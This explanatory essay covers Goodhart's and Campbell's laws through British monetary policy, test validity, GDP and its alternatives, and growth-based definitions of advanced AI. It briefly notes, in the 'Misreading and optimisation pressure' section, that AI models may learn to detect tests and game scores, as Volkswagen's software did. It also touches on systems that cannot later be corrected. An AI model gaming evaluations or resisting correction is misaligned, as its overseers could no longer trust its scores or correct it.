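# Why AI capability tests and economic indicators such as GDP mislead when taken for the thing they measure

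## Measures, targets and definitions

A measure, or proxy, is a number that people use in place of something harder to observe, called the construct, such as intelligence, prosperity or skill at a job. An examination mark stands in for knowledge of a subject, gross domestic product (GDP) for how well off a country is, and a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models) for what a model can do. People choose these numbers because the number and the construct went together in the cases they have examined. Problems arise when someone uses the number in a setting where the two no longer go together, when people work to raise the number itself, or when people start to define the construct by the number. Economists and psychologists encountered these problems decades before anyone scored a language model, and the best-known statement of them came from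 a central bank.

### The money supply in Britain, 1970 to 1974

In the late 1960s the Bank of England wanted to know whether the amount of money people held moved predictably with their incomes and with interest rates. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist who had joined the Bank in 1968, and his colleague Andrew Crockett published a study finding that it did. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that the relation looked quite stable for both narrow money, or M1 (roughly, cash and current accounts), and broad money, or M3, which also includes deposits that earn interest. The authorities had controlled bank lending directly since 1939, almost without a break, and the Bank thought the controls were harmful and increasingly easy to get round. If the demand for money fell predictably as interest rates rose, the Bank could drop the controls and steer money growth with interest rates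 alone.

In the lecture *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), the Governor of the Bank of England gave another reason for watching the quantity of money. Inflation had become high and erratic. An interest rate of 10% may be expensive or cheap depending on how borrowers expect prices to change, and nobody can observe those expectations, whereas the money stock could at least be counted. So in September 1971 the Bank lifted the ceilings on lending and started a new system, Competition and Credit Control, in which it watched and managed the growth of money.

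The equations failed almost at once. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted them to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten. In eight of those, the miss was more than twice the standard error, which measures the equation's typical miss on the older data. The M1 equation did better, with only two misses of that size. Over the two years to September 1973, M3 grew by about 26% a year and M1 by about 10%.

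Hacche's explanation was the reform. Banks had given up their agreements on interest rates and now competed for large deposits. According to Goodhart, they offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Each such loan raised M3 without anyone buying or producing anything more. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large deposits) to the equations helped Hacche explain the growth of M3, but he warned that 1972 and 1973 might be a poor guide to later years.

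Critics of this reading said that policy had simply been too loose. Goodhart's account supports them, since he reports that M3 surged before inflation did and fell before inflation fell. Nearly all of Britain's monetarists concluded that broad money was still the number to watch. So although M3 had stopped following its equation, it may still have carried information about inflation.

A policy that relied on the old relation changed the conditions that had kept it stable, and this was enough to break it. The banks wanted market share and were not trying to hit an official number for M3 by trickery. Britain did not yet have a public target. The Bank of England dates publicly declared targets to 1976, and describes money growth before then as an internal aim.

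### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart described the episode at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper, calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". He had noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always concerned whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. From this he made a joke law, which he gives in *Goodhart's law* (2018) as any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He calls it a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In his 1997 memoir he leaves out "tend to" and writes that when a government relies on a regularity for control, the regularity will collapse.

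The economist Robert Lucas separately analysed the problem in what economists call the Lucas critique. People adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so a relation that held under the old policy is a poor guide to the new one. Goodhart thinks his own law is slightly broader because the authorities adjust their behaviour too. Once they have set a target, they want to report that they met it, so they may ignore manipulation of the outcome by the people they regulate.

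Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with noting the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. In the reprint, Campbell (2011), he writes that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

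Both halves appear in his example of the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Departments came under pressure when the rate was low, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries. The researcher Jerome Skolnick believed that some burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. This practice made the statistic inaccurate and justice worse.

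Campbell admits that most of his evidence is anecdotal, but his comparison from Chicago is a good example. Officials there took elaborate precautions to protect the vote count and very few to protect the census, yet people distrusted the vote and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while the census had played almost no part in political decisions until recently.

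The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about the auditing of British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* points out that she was discussing examinations. The more everyone expects an upper second-class degree, the less the degree class distinguishes between students.

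The three statements make different claims, although people treat them as one law. Goodhart's is about a relation between two quantities and an authority that uses that relation for control, and it does not require anybody to cheat. Campbell's is about incentives. It describes an effect that comes in degrees, and it is the only one that covers damage to the thing the indicator was supposed to track. Strathern's applies to any measure and treats the damage as all or nothing, which makes it the easiest to remember and the hardest to defend as written. Campbell mentions that the American cost-of-living index seemed fairly immune to distortion even though governments were already using it to make decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out why. Pressure on a measure usually makes it worse, but one has to investigate how much.

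### Signs and definitions

Campbell describes a different failure in an experiment in Texarkana. Schools there hired private contractors to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. After an outside evaluator uncovered this, the contractors argued that the agreed goal was by definition a better score on that one test, and that they had achieved it.

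Most people found this scandalous. The contractors treated a high score as the definition of having learned the material, when it is only a *corollary*, meaning something that normally follows from an ability and so is a sign of it. Even if everyone who has the ability passes, it does not follow that everyone who passes has the ability, just as rain wets the street but a wet street may mean a burst pipe. Inferring ability from a pass works as a rule of thumb as long as other ways of passing are rare.

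Passing a test is good evidence of an ability only if people without the ability rarely pass. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 candidates, 100 have the ability and 90 of them pass. If 1% of the other 900 also pass, by luck or otherwise, there are 99 passes, and a candidate who passes has a 91% chance of having the ability. If a preparation course teaches the format and the favourite questions, and half of the 900 pass as a result, there are 540 passes. Only 90 of those are still from able candidates, so the chance falls to 17%.

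| Share of the others who pass | Able candidates who pass | Others who pass | Chance that a pass means ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

(In general, if a share *p* of candidates have the ability, a fraction *s* of them pass, and a fraction *f* of the others pass, the chance is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).)

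Able candidates pass 90% of the time in every row, so an examiner who checked the test only on known experts would get the same reassuring result each time. The differences between rows come entirely from the pass rate among people who lack the ability, which the examiner would see only by testing such people too.

In the bottom row the able and the others pass equally often, so the examiner learns nothing from a pass beyond the one-in-ten share she started with. When half of the others pass, the figure is 17%, and she still learns something from a pass, but much less than she thinks. A fail keeps most of its value as evidence in that case, because only ten of the 460 candidates who fail, about 2%, have the ability. So a test can remain quite good for showing that someone lacks an ability even after it has become nearly useless for showing that they have it.

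None of this can be stated if ability is defined as passing the test. Under the contractors' definition, all 540 passers are able, so the last column is 100% in every row and no evidence could lower it. Such definitions are useful because two parties can check them and a contract can refer to them. For some purposes the number is the goal, as with the height a pole vaulter clears. But the Texarkana schools wanted educated children, and the test was only a sign of that.

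### Misreading and optimisation pressure

The preparation course is an example of optimisation pressure, meaning effort by people or a training process to raise the measure itself. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts an extreme case in which Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The essay argues that AI models can develop similar behaviour without any engineer intending it, because developers feed test results back into training, and training reinforces whatever raises the score.

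A measure can also mislead when nobody is trying to influence it. *Misreading* is taking a measure to show something that it was not built to show. For example, suppose the test in the table is in its good condition, with only 1% of people who lack the ability passing. If 100,000 people take it and just 100 have the ability, 90 of those 100 pass, and so do 999 of the others. Someone who passes then has about an 8% chance of having the ability. Nobody has crammed or cheated and the questions are the same, but the chance is no longer 91% because it depends on who takes the test as well as on the test itself.

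Campbell writes that, for many crimes, a change in the recorded rate reflects what the police are doing more than how many crimes people commit. A town that hires more officers may record more crime for that reason alone. A newspaper that then reports a crime wave has misread the figure, though everyone involved was honest and no one wanted the number to go up.

The two failures need different repairs. Secret questions, fresh questions and outside auditors help against optimisation pressure. They don't help the town with the new officers, which needs other evidence about crime, such as a survey of victims. Manheim makes much the same distinction when he separates choosing metrics closer to the real goal from stopping people from exploiting the gap that remains. Using several imperfect indicators together might help with both. Campbell assumed that it would, but he notes that Ridgeway, an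 earlier writer on performance measures, had doubted it.

In psychology, *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a construct, such as arithmetic ability. It applies to an interpretation of the score for a particular group and purpose, not to the test by itself. Written arithmetic problems in English may measure arithmetic well among ten-year-olds who grew up speaking English, but they mostly measure English when given to a child who has just started learning the language.

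The evidence can take several forms. In 1959 Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a score should agree with other measures of the same construct that use different methods, and agree much less with measures of different constructs. If pupils' scores on an arithmetic test correlate more closely with their reading scores than with their scores on another arithmetic test, the test is probably measuring a good deal of reading ability. Researchers can also study how people arrive at their answers and whether the scores predict anything outside the exam room.

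Evidence that an indicator tracks its target covers only the conditions in which it was gathered. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose this value when the score becomes the goal of the teaching. Similarly, the Bank of England in 1971 had nearly eight years of evidence of a reasonable fit between M3, incomes and interest rates, all of it from banks working under the old controls.

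### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The name "Goodhart's law" is used for so many different things that finer divisions are useful. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, argued on the institute's blog that the law covers at least four different phenomena (MIRI, 2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then worked out the scheme. The paper examines what happens when people use a metric to improve something and keep going until further effort is "ineffective or harmful".

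The *regressional* variant needs only noise. A score reflects both the construct and luck, so picking the highest score also selects for luck. The applicant who interviews best out of fifty was probably also having a good day, and turns out a little less impressive in the job. The noisier the interviews, the larger the drop. The same effect may explain some of what happened to the central banks. They chose whichever definition of money had the tidiest record, and a tidy record is partly luck, so some disappointment was to be expected. But this effect alone would leave the chosen definition about as unreliable as the rest, and Goodhart observed that it usually did worse than the rest.

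In the *extremal* variant, a relation that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. People who sleep eight hours a night tend to be healthier than people who sleep five, but someone who sleeps fifteen is probably ill.

The *causal* variant arises when the measure is correlated with the construct but does not cause it, so changing the measure directly leaves the construct unchanged. For example, holding a thermometer under cold water lowers the reading but not the fever.

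The *adversarial* variant arises only when other people with their own aims know which number the decision-maker is watching. For example, a seller who knows that buyers take fresh paint as a sign of good upkeep paints over the damp in a house.

Only the last of these variants involves gaming, so "people will game it" is a poor summary of Goodhart's law. The Bank's own case seems closest to the causal variant. M3 and national income had moved together under one set of banking rules, and banks then found a way to expand M3 that had little to do with income. All four variants assume that someone selects or acts on the metric. The newspaper with its crime wave only read a figure, and the four variants mostly don't cover such misreadings.

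It matters a great deal in practice whether further effort to raise a proxy is merely ineffective or harmful. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the harmful case, in which raising the proxy reduces what its designers wanted, "strong Goodhart". They argue that this is plausibly the default when developers train general-purpose AI hard enough on an imperfect objective, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on how far to push. The argument that it is the default depends on the shape of the gap between objective and intention, which nobody has measured for a real system. Their more modest claim that the breaking point can't be known in advance is easier to accept. In March 1972 the Bank of England published a further study of its money equations, in which L. D. D. Price found them accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", although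 the M3 equation had by then been failing for about two quarters.

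## GDP as a measure of national prosperity

Gross domestic product is the market value of the final goods and services that people and firms produce inside a country in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. The word "final" prevents double counting. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for £1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for £2, and the baker sells the bread for £4, GDP rises by £4 and not by £7. Statisticians can arrive at the £4 in three ways. They can add up what buyers spend on final products, or the value that each business adds to what it bought (£1 + £1 + £2), or the wages, profits and other incomes that come out of that value. For a whole country, the spending version is

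GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

where investment includes goods that firms have made but not yet sold. Statisticians subtract imports because the other terms include things that foreigners made. To compare one year with another they also remove the effect of inflation, and the growth rate they get depends somewhat on which year's prices they use.

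Much of what people value falls outside this definition. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated that unpaid household work in 2016, such as cooking, cleaning and looking after children, was worth £1.24 trillion, equivalent to 63% of GDP, but almost none of it is included in GDP. If a father takes his daughter out of a paid nursery and looks after her himself, GDP falls. A free online map adds little to GDP beyond the advertising it carries. When a company fells a forest, statisticians add the timber to GDP but don't subtract the lost forest, just as they don't subtract the wear on machines and buildings (hence "gross"). GDP is also a total, so it doesn't show whether the income goes to everyone or to a few people.

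### From the Depression to a growth target

When the Great Depression began, American policymakers could only guess how far the economy had shrunk. In 1932 the Senate passed a resolution from Robert La Follette telling the Department of Commerce to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette thought more federal spending would help end the slump, but nobody had enough information to decide where the money should go. The department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute. The acknowledgements in the department's report, *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), describe him as "in full charge of the work".

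In *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) defined national income as the market value of everything produced minus the goods and equipment used up in producing it. He found that income paid out to individuals fell by 40%, from $81.1 billion in 1929 to $48.9 billion in 1932. Income produced, which also includes the profits businesses keep and the losses they make, fell by 53%. Prices also fell, so the purchasing power of the income paid out fell less than its dollar value. Kuznets thought it might have dropped by about 25%, though he had no satisfactory price index.

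He also broke down the total. In the basic industries where he could separate wages from salaries, wages fell by 60% and salaries by 41%, while property income across the whole economy fell by only 30%. The overall fall of 40% did not show how much worse the Depression was for wage earners than for people living on interest and dividends.

Kuznets expected people to misuse the national income total. Prime Economics' *Origins of National Income* reprints passages from the Senate report in which he complains that readers take a 30% fall in national income to mean a 30% fall in welfare, or think that a country with twice the income of another is twice "as well off". He writes that a definite number often misleads people into thinking that the thing it measures is equally precise and simple. He also lists what he left out, beginning with the unpaid services of family members, which he regarded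 as part of family life rather than the nation's business life.

In the report's most quoted sentence, Kuznets warns that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), the final report of an expert group on alternatives to GDP, quotes it in that form, but the original sentence continues "as defined above". Those words matter because Kuznets thought that a different definition could come closer to welfare. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* reproduces a passage from 1937 in which he proposes subtracting whatever a more enlightened society would regard as "dis-service rather than service", including all spending on armaments.

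The Second World War made this proposal hopeless. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in the same article, explains that the president would soon want a measure of the country's total capacity to produce that did not count arms spending as a reduction in output. The Commerce Department's wartime estimates of gross national product (GNP), the output of a country's residents and their property at home or abroad, therefore included weapons. This made sense for planners who needed to know how many tanks the country could build and how much would be left for consumers. But including weapons means that GDP, which later replaced GNP as the headline figure, can rise because a country has gone to war.

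The OECD (2018), an organisation of mostly rich countries, dates the general adoption of GDP to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, and writes that GDP growth was considered a good proxy for development until the 1970s. By then growth had also become a goal in itself. In 1961 the OECD's members set a target of raising their combined output by 50% within the decade. *The Growth Paradigm in the Spotlight* (Schmelzer, 2016) uses the OECD's archives to trace how growth came to look like a self-evident goal, and attributes much of this to international bodies, which standardised the accounts and harmonised growth policies. Governments later wrote GDP into rules as well. The European Union's treaties, for example, set reference values of 3% of GDP for a member's deficit and 60% for its debt.

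### Where output and welfare part

In the United Nations expert group's example from Northern America, median GDP per person rose by 24% over about two decades from 2000, from $43,143 to $53,659 a year. Healthy life expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health, rose to 68.3 years but stopped improving in the early 2010s. It was already falling before the COVID-19 pandemic, and ended at just under 67, about where it had started. In Eastern Africa, GDP per person rose by two thirds, from $509 to $846, while the Biodiversity Intactness Index, an estimate of how much of a region's original wildlife remains, fell from 73% to 68%.

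Anyone who takes the growth figures as a measure of health or nature is misreading them, even if nobody has manipulated them. The group picked the two regions as illustrations, and its charts don't show that growth caused either decline. Over longer periods, people in most countries have become healthier as they have become richer.

The group goes further on public opinion. It points out that world output shrank in only two years between 1980 and 2025 (2009 and 2020), while distrust of governments and anxiety about jobs and the environment grew. It concludes that a measure that so consistently fails to reflect people's experience "has stopped being a reliable guide". This seems too strong, because GDP was never a guide to public mood, and people may distrust their government for reasons that have little to do with how well they live. By Kuznets's standard, the mistake was to expect GDP to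 measure public mood.

### Ireland in 2015

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Employment grew by less than 3% that year. The economist Paul Krugman called the GDP figure "leprechaun economics", but the statisticians had followed the international rules.

A small number of multinational companies moved assets, mostly patents and other intellectual property, onto the books of Irish subsidiaries. Suppose a company pays a contractor in Asia to make a device and sells it in Germany. If the company's Irish subsidiary owns the design and the finished devices, each sale counts as an Irish export and the profit becomes part of Irish GDP, although nobody in Ireland is doing any more work. The companies did this mainly for tax reasons and had no interest in Ireland's growth rate, much as British banks in 1971 had no interest in M3, a measure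 of the money supply.

Economists normally account for foreign profits with gross national income (GNI), which subtracts the income that goes to foreign owners. In this case GNI was distorted too. Suppose the relocated patents earn €10 billion in a year and depreciate by €7 billion. GDP rises by the full €10 billion. The company's profit after depreciation is €3 billion, and statisticians subtract only that amount as the foreign owners' income. GNI therefore rises by €7 billion, which no Irish resident receives.

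A review group led by Philip Lane, then governor of Ireland's central bank, recommended a modified version of GNI, called GNI*, which the statistics office has published since 2017. GNI* also subtracts the depreciation on relocated intellectual property and on aircraft that leasing companies own in Ireland, and it excludes the retained profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but little of their other activity. In the example above, GNI* does not change.

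Ireland's modified gross national income (GNI*) was about two thirds of its GDP in 2016 and less than 60% in 2023. The two can also move in opposite directions. In the first annual figures for 2023, GDP fell by 5.5% while GNI* grew by 5%. Irish economists now routinely use GNI* to judge, for example, how heavy the national debt is, and it has worked for that purpose. But creating it depended on knowing which few kinds of transaction had distorted GDP, and it does not help with international comparisons, since other countries don't compile it and the European rules still refer to GDP.

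### Officials who report their own growth

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of the Chinese province of Liaoning and later premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made". According to a leaked diplomatic cable, Li preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. In January 2017 Liaoning's governor admitted that officials there had falsified fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. Chinese officials' promotions depended partly on economic performance, and they supplied the figures used to measure it.

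Such admissions are rare, so economists look for signs of exaggeration in data that officials do not control. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images of lights at night. Towns and roads become brighter as an economy grows, and a government can't easily fake the images. The study covers 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, with GDP figures from the World Bank and a measure of political freedom from Freedom House, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title.

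Martinez compares elasticities, the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1% change in light. Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with 3% growth in reported GDP among democracies, which Martinez takes as the honest benchmark, and 4.05% among autocracies. If nothing else explains the difference, autocracies are reporting 1.35 times their true growth. Martinez estimates that autocracies do overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, a country that really grows by 4% a year reports 5.4%. After twenty years, its official GDP is 2.9 times its starting level, while its true GDP is 2.2 times that level.

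The assumption that nothing else explains the difference is questionable. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) analyses how well lights predict local economic activity, and finds that the elasticity depends on noise in the light signal, the size of the areas and how unevenly activity is spread within them. It recommends estimating the elasticity separately wherever it differs between countries. Autocracies might also get more of their growth from mines or heavy industry, which produce a lot of income for the light they give off. Their elasticity could then be higher even if their accounts were honest.

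Martinez still finds the gap after accounting for many country characteristics. More persuasively, the gap is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer checks. For example, a poor country can lose access to the World Bank's cheapest loans once its income per person passes a threshold, so until then its government has a reason not to exaggerate. Martinez finds the gap only after countries have passed the threshold. It's hard to see why mines would matter only above that threshold, although autocracies that have become richer may differ from poorer ones in other ways.

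Official figures can also be too low. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013) discusses earlier estimates for 1992 to 2006, in which Burundi's official growth averaged −0.3% a year, while growth estimated from the lights averaged 2.9%. Burundi was in a civil war for most of those years, and a statistical office that can't reach much of the country may miss growth. In the same estimates, Myanmar, then under military rule, reported growth of 10% a year, compared with 3.3% estimated from the lights. A gap in one country therefore doesn't prove that its government lied, and Martinez's 35% is an average, so it doesn't show that any particular regime exaggerated its growth.

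*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) applies the idea to cities and, as a check, compares ranks instead of using a common elasticity. If a city ranks tenth for reported GDP but fortieth for brightness at night, the gap is treated as a sign of over-reporting, although a city whose industries operate by day could show the same gap with accurate figures. The study finds less apparent over-reporting where social media carried articles with specific GDP data, and no such pattern for articles without the data. This is an association, but it is consistent with officials exaggerating less when the public can check the figures.

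Lights are useful as evidence because hardly anyone tries to influence them. A mayor whose promotion depended on brightness could install more street lamps.

### The case for GDP

GDP still serves its original purpose well, which was to show governments how much an economy produces and whether it is shrinking. John Maynard Keynes used Kuznets's figures to estimate that each extra dollar of spending raised American national income by about $2.50, a multiplier of 2.5. With that multiplier, Prime Economics explains, a government facing a £100 billion fall in output needs to spend about £40 billion more to restore it. Figures on health and happiness could not replace GDP in that calculation. Even the United Nations group calls GDP indispensable and credits growth with enabling governments to pay for schools and health systems.

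Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, economists at Stanford, tested how badly GDP does as a measure of welfare. Their paper *Beyond GDP?* (2016) imagines someone who is about to live a randomly chosen life in some country, without knowing whether it will be rich or poor, long or short. In a simple version of their model, expected welfare over that life is

*e* × (*u* + log *c* + *v* − *σ*² / 2)

Here *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v* is the value of leisure, and *σ*² is the variance of log consumption, a measure of inequality. The constant *u* sets how much an extra year of life is worth. Jones and Klenow calculate what share of American consumption would make this person indifferent between a random life in the United States and a random life in the other country. An answer of 50% means that the other country is as good as an America in which everyone consumes half as much.

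Across countries, the correlation between this measure and GDP per person is 0.98. Someone who knew only GDP would put the countries in nearly the right order. The levels are often quite different, however, as in these examples from the 2000s:

| Country | GDP per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 97 |
| France | 67 | 92 |
| Russia | 37 | 21 |
| South Africa | 16 | 7 |
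| China | 10 | 6 |
| India | 6 | 3 |

France compares better with the United States on welfare than on GDP because its people live longer, work less and are more equal than Americans. South Africa compares worse, mostly because of short lives and extreme inequality. The two measures typically differ by about 35%.

A correlation of 0.98 is compatible with gaps of this size because some countries are dozens of times richer than others, so an error of a third in each country's figure barely changes the overall pattern. GDP is therefore a reliable guide to whether people in France are better off than people in India, but it is much less reliable for comparing France with Britain, or one country with itself five years earlier, which are the comparisons governments usually care about.

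Where the data go back to the 1980s, Jones and Klenow found that welfare grew by an average of 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%. The gap arose mainly because people were living longer, so GDP growth understated how much life had improved. But the welfare figure depends on the value that they assign to a year of life, and their measure leaves out the environment, crime and political freedom.

### Dashboards and other repairs

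The United Nations Development Programme has published an alternative, the Human Development Index, since 1990, which combines income per person, schooling and life expectancy into one number. A single number is easy to report, but somebody has to decide how much income a year of schooling is worth, and changing the weights can change how countries rank.

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on how to measure prosperity. Their 2009 report advised governments to look at household income and consumption instead of production, to consider wealth and how income, consumption and wealth are distributed, and to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. It also recommended measuring present well-being separately from sustainability, since combining them in one number would be like adding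 a car's speed to its remaining fuel when the driver needs to know each.

Several governments have since built dashboards, sets of indicators that they publish side by side without combining them. The United Nations group names Bhutan, Canada, Ecuador, Italy, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Statisticians have also revised the System of National Accounts, which sets the international rules for calculating GDP. The 2025 edition places more emphasis on well-being and sustainability, but countries are not due to implement it fully until 2030, and the group expects many to find this hard.

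The group published its own proposal in May 2026, a dashboard of 31 indicators. They cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet; present well-being, including health, education, security and life satisfaction; inequality and poverty; and the resources a country passes on to later generations, from machinery to nature. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments already report on. The group also wants a few headline indicators, but has left their design for later.

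Governments have made only modest changes so far. Mexico reported at a July 2026 meeting that it had mapped 21 of the 31 indicators (United Nations, 2026). Britain tracks 59 well-being indicators and connects them to spending decisions through the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether a project is worth its cost. Since 2016, Italy has required its finance ministry to report on well-being indicators in budget documents. None of these countries has stopped using GDP, and it is unclear how many decisions the new figures have changed.

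UN member states resumed their discussions in November 2026 with consultations meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. A paper circulated to them in September, after more than 160 submissions, records a disagreement about headline numbers. Some contributors want none, some want a few and some want a single index. Participants in the expert group's consultations warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. But a single index would hide the differences that a dashboard is supposed to show, such as rising incomes alongside disappearing wildlife in Eastern Africa.

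A dashboard does less to stop officials from exaggerating. Governments compile most of the proposed indicators themselves, and the September paper suggests that the new measures could eventually help inform decisions about development finance. If Martinez is right about the World Bank's threshold, the growth a government reports already depends partly on whether the figure would lose it cheap loans, and it could adjust its figures for poverty or schooling for the same reason.

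## Economic growth as a measure of AI progress

Since about 2018, AI forecasters have used economic growth as a sign of how capable AI has become. If machines could do most human work, output should rise much faster than it does now, and statistical offices already measure output. Several researchers and executives have therefore defined advanced AI by a growth rate, and two companies reportedly defined it by a profit figure in a contract.

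### Definitions by growth rate

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. She needed a definition that did not depend on how the software worked or whether it resembled a human mind. According to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), she defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, so she meant about 30% a year.

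Cotra's definition assumes full use, so such software would still count as transformative if regulation or slow adoption held growth at 3% for years after it existed. The drawback is that forecasters can only estimate how fast the economy would grow under full use, because nobody can observe it.

Another dispute was over the speed of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expected it to take months or less, with little warning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected weaker systems to transform the economy first. To settle the dispute, he proposed in 2018 that takeoff would count as slow if world output doubled over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Both camps could check this afterwards against actual growth.

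Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested a lower figure in a podcast interview in February 2025. He wanted a way to tell whether AI was living up to its developers' claims, and said the real benchmark was the world growing at 10%. He dismissed companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of what people can do, as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

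| | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World economy now | 3% | 23 years |
| Nadella's benchmark | 10% | 7 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

These thresholds only make sense for the world or for a large group of rich countries. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades, mostly by adopting technology that other countries already had, and Ireland reported 26% in 2015 because a few companies moved their patents there.

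### The OpenAI–Microsoft contract

Nadella also had a commercial reason to distrust declarations of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its rights covered only technology OpenAI developed before AGI, so the two companies needed to agree on what AGI was. Their contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

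That wording leaves open questions such as which work counts and how many jobs make up "most". OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025).

In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the definition about valuable work, so a system would have to meet both. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

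Profit is a poor sign of general intelligence because it depends so much on competition. If five companies had equally capable systems, they might undercut one another until none of them made much money. A company can also make $100 billion without such a system, as Apple has done many times over, mostly by selling phones. The phrase "able to generate" was also open to dispute, since OpenAI could have argued that a system had the ability long before it had earned the money. But the threshold did protect Microsoft, which had paid for access and did not want to lose it before the investors had their return.

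The companies then gradually reduced how much depended on whether AGI had been reached. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The panel's verdict still affected the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

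Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft signed new terms. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. The companies had replaced the measure with dates, which can't be disputed but are unrelated to intelligence.

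### Why growth may come too late

Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in 2020 that economic growth is a bad measure of when advanced AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will go. People who fear a catastrophe from AI want to know how long they have to prevent it. In his view, the date that matters to them is therefore the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. It could come well before any visible disaster, for example when a company deploys a system that nobody can later correct.

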